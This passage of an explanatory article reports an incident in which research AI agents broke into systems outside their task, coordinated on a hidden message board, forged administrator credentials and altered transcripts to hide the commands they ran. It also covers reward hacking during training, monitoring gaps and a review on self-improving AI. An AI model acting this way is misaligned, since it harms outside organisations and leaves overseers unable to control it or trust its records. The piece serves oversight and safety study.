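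The investigators also had to trust the reviewer's honesty. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the rest on an unreleased research model. The investigators did not catch the reviewer lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A model from another developer might have been less likely to share the attackers' faults, although it could have had different ones.

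A reviewer also needs an accurate record. Some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The automated review found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, but missed at least one case the investigators knew about. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Yet Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both can be true only if the monitors use a different record from those transcripts.

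People can check part of the work by sampling. Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Sampling is much less useful for finding rare events. If people reread 300 randomly chosen messages that an automated reviewer had passed as harmless and found no mistakes, they could be 95 per cent confident that the reviewer was wrong about fewer than 1 per cent of the messages it passed. Among 70,000 messages, it could still have missed nearly 700 harmful ones, and the message board had started with a single request for help.

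### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family and locking away the weights. On 25 July it also stopped training and running the research model and the models derived from it. But on 29 July it found another version from the same family still in use, which shows that a developer can lose track of a model's copies even if it has never published the model.

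OpenAI is extending its automated monitoring of chains of thought and aims to cover every model that has access to tools. It wants the system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff are on call day and night for the most serious alerts, and are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a better rule than the one on-call staff seem to have followed in June, because uncertainty now leads to a pause. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

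OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In its early experiments, the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. OpenAI is the only source for these results. It also designed both checks after learning what the agents had done, so they may work less well against behaviour it hasn't seen.

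Wijk and colleagues confirmed how the agents collaborated, but OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so the account of the warning in May and of the later break-ins at OpenAI comes from the company alone. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or planned changes. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. METR has called for deeper investigations that would trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's remedies address the cause. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months.

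It is also unclear who should be held responsible for the intrusion. Schneier asks why the US government has not charged OpenAI under its computer crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet. Morris released his program deliberately, though, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent may matter in a criminal case, but it does not settle who should pay for the damage.

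### Systems that change themselves

The agents did not retrain themselves during the attack, but OpenAI's earlier training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind it. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a good score, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems increased in training runs that contributed to the research model.

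*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a September 2026 review by Gong, Bi and colleagues, examines what happens when AI systems take over more of this process. It describes a system after t rounds of improvement as S_t = (B_t, A_t, θ_t), where B is the computing environment it runs in, A is its stored notes, skills and tools, and θ is its weights. In each round, an updater proposes changes based on recent experience and an evaluator helps choose among them, which gives the next state, S_(t+1). People can judge every version by the same standard if they keep the evaluator fixed, but if the system can alter it, a later version may pass only because the test has become easier.

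The review's governance principles amount to four measures, and the Hugging Face intrusion shows why each would be difficult to apply:

- Developers can limit what a system may change. An agent might be free to edit its notes but not its permissions. OpenAI had set limits too, but its agents found a way round them through a service they all shared.
- They can test each change before accepting it. The test has to measure safety separately from success at the task, because a test that rewards only success will favour an agent that gets there by breaking the rules.
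- They can require approval from a person or program that the system cannot alter. In July, OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials that the software store accepted, so an approval recorded in that store would have been worth little.
- They can keep records of every change and earlier versions to go back to. The records must be out of the system's reach, or it could falsify them as some agents falsified parts of their transcripts.

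These measures resemble the FDA's change control plans. But a medical device maker proposes a few specific changes, while a self-improving system might generate thousands that nobody foresaw. People would not have time to approve each one, just as they would not have time to read all the agents' messages.

Going back to an earlier version is also difficult. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that finds a way round a permission check and saves the workaround as a skill. The skill earns high scores, so the agent uses it in later programs, and a developer trains another model on them. Deleting the skill does not remove the workaround from those programs or from the new model's weights. Searching the training data for it may not help either, because experiments have shown that a model can pass on a trait through data that does not visibly contain it.

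Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. Staff erased the agents' messages when they rebuilt the software store on 6 July, but two days later agents running on the research model built a new message board. OpenAI had trained that model while agents were using the earlier board. It thinks the training probably made the idea more obvious to them, though persistent agents might have found it anyway. On 19 July agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access.

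To undo a bad change fully, a developer needs to know which notes, programs and models came from it. The developer can then delete or retrain all of them, or restore versions from before the change, losing any useful improvements made since. Gong and colleagues mention an experimental method, MemTX, that records where an agent's memories came from and what depends on them. A developer can use such records to find what needs checking, but still has to test each model because two related models may share a fault for some other reason.

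The four measures are proposals, and Gong and colleagues did not test them together on a self-improving system. The research they review offers more evidence about the dangers, such as false memories that lead agents to take unauthorised actions. Researchers have also tested ways to preserve a model's safeguards during fine-tuning, but they do not yet know whether these protections survive many different updates in a row.
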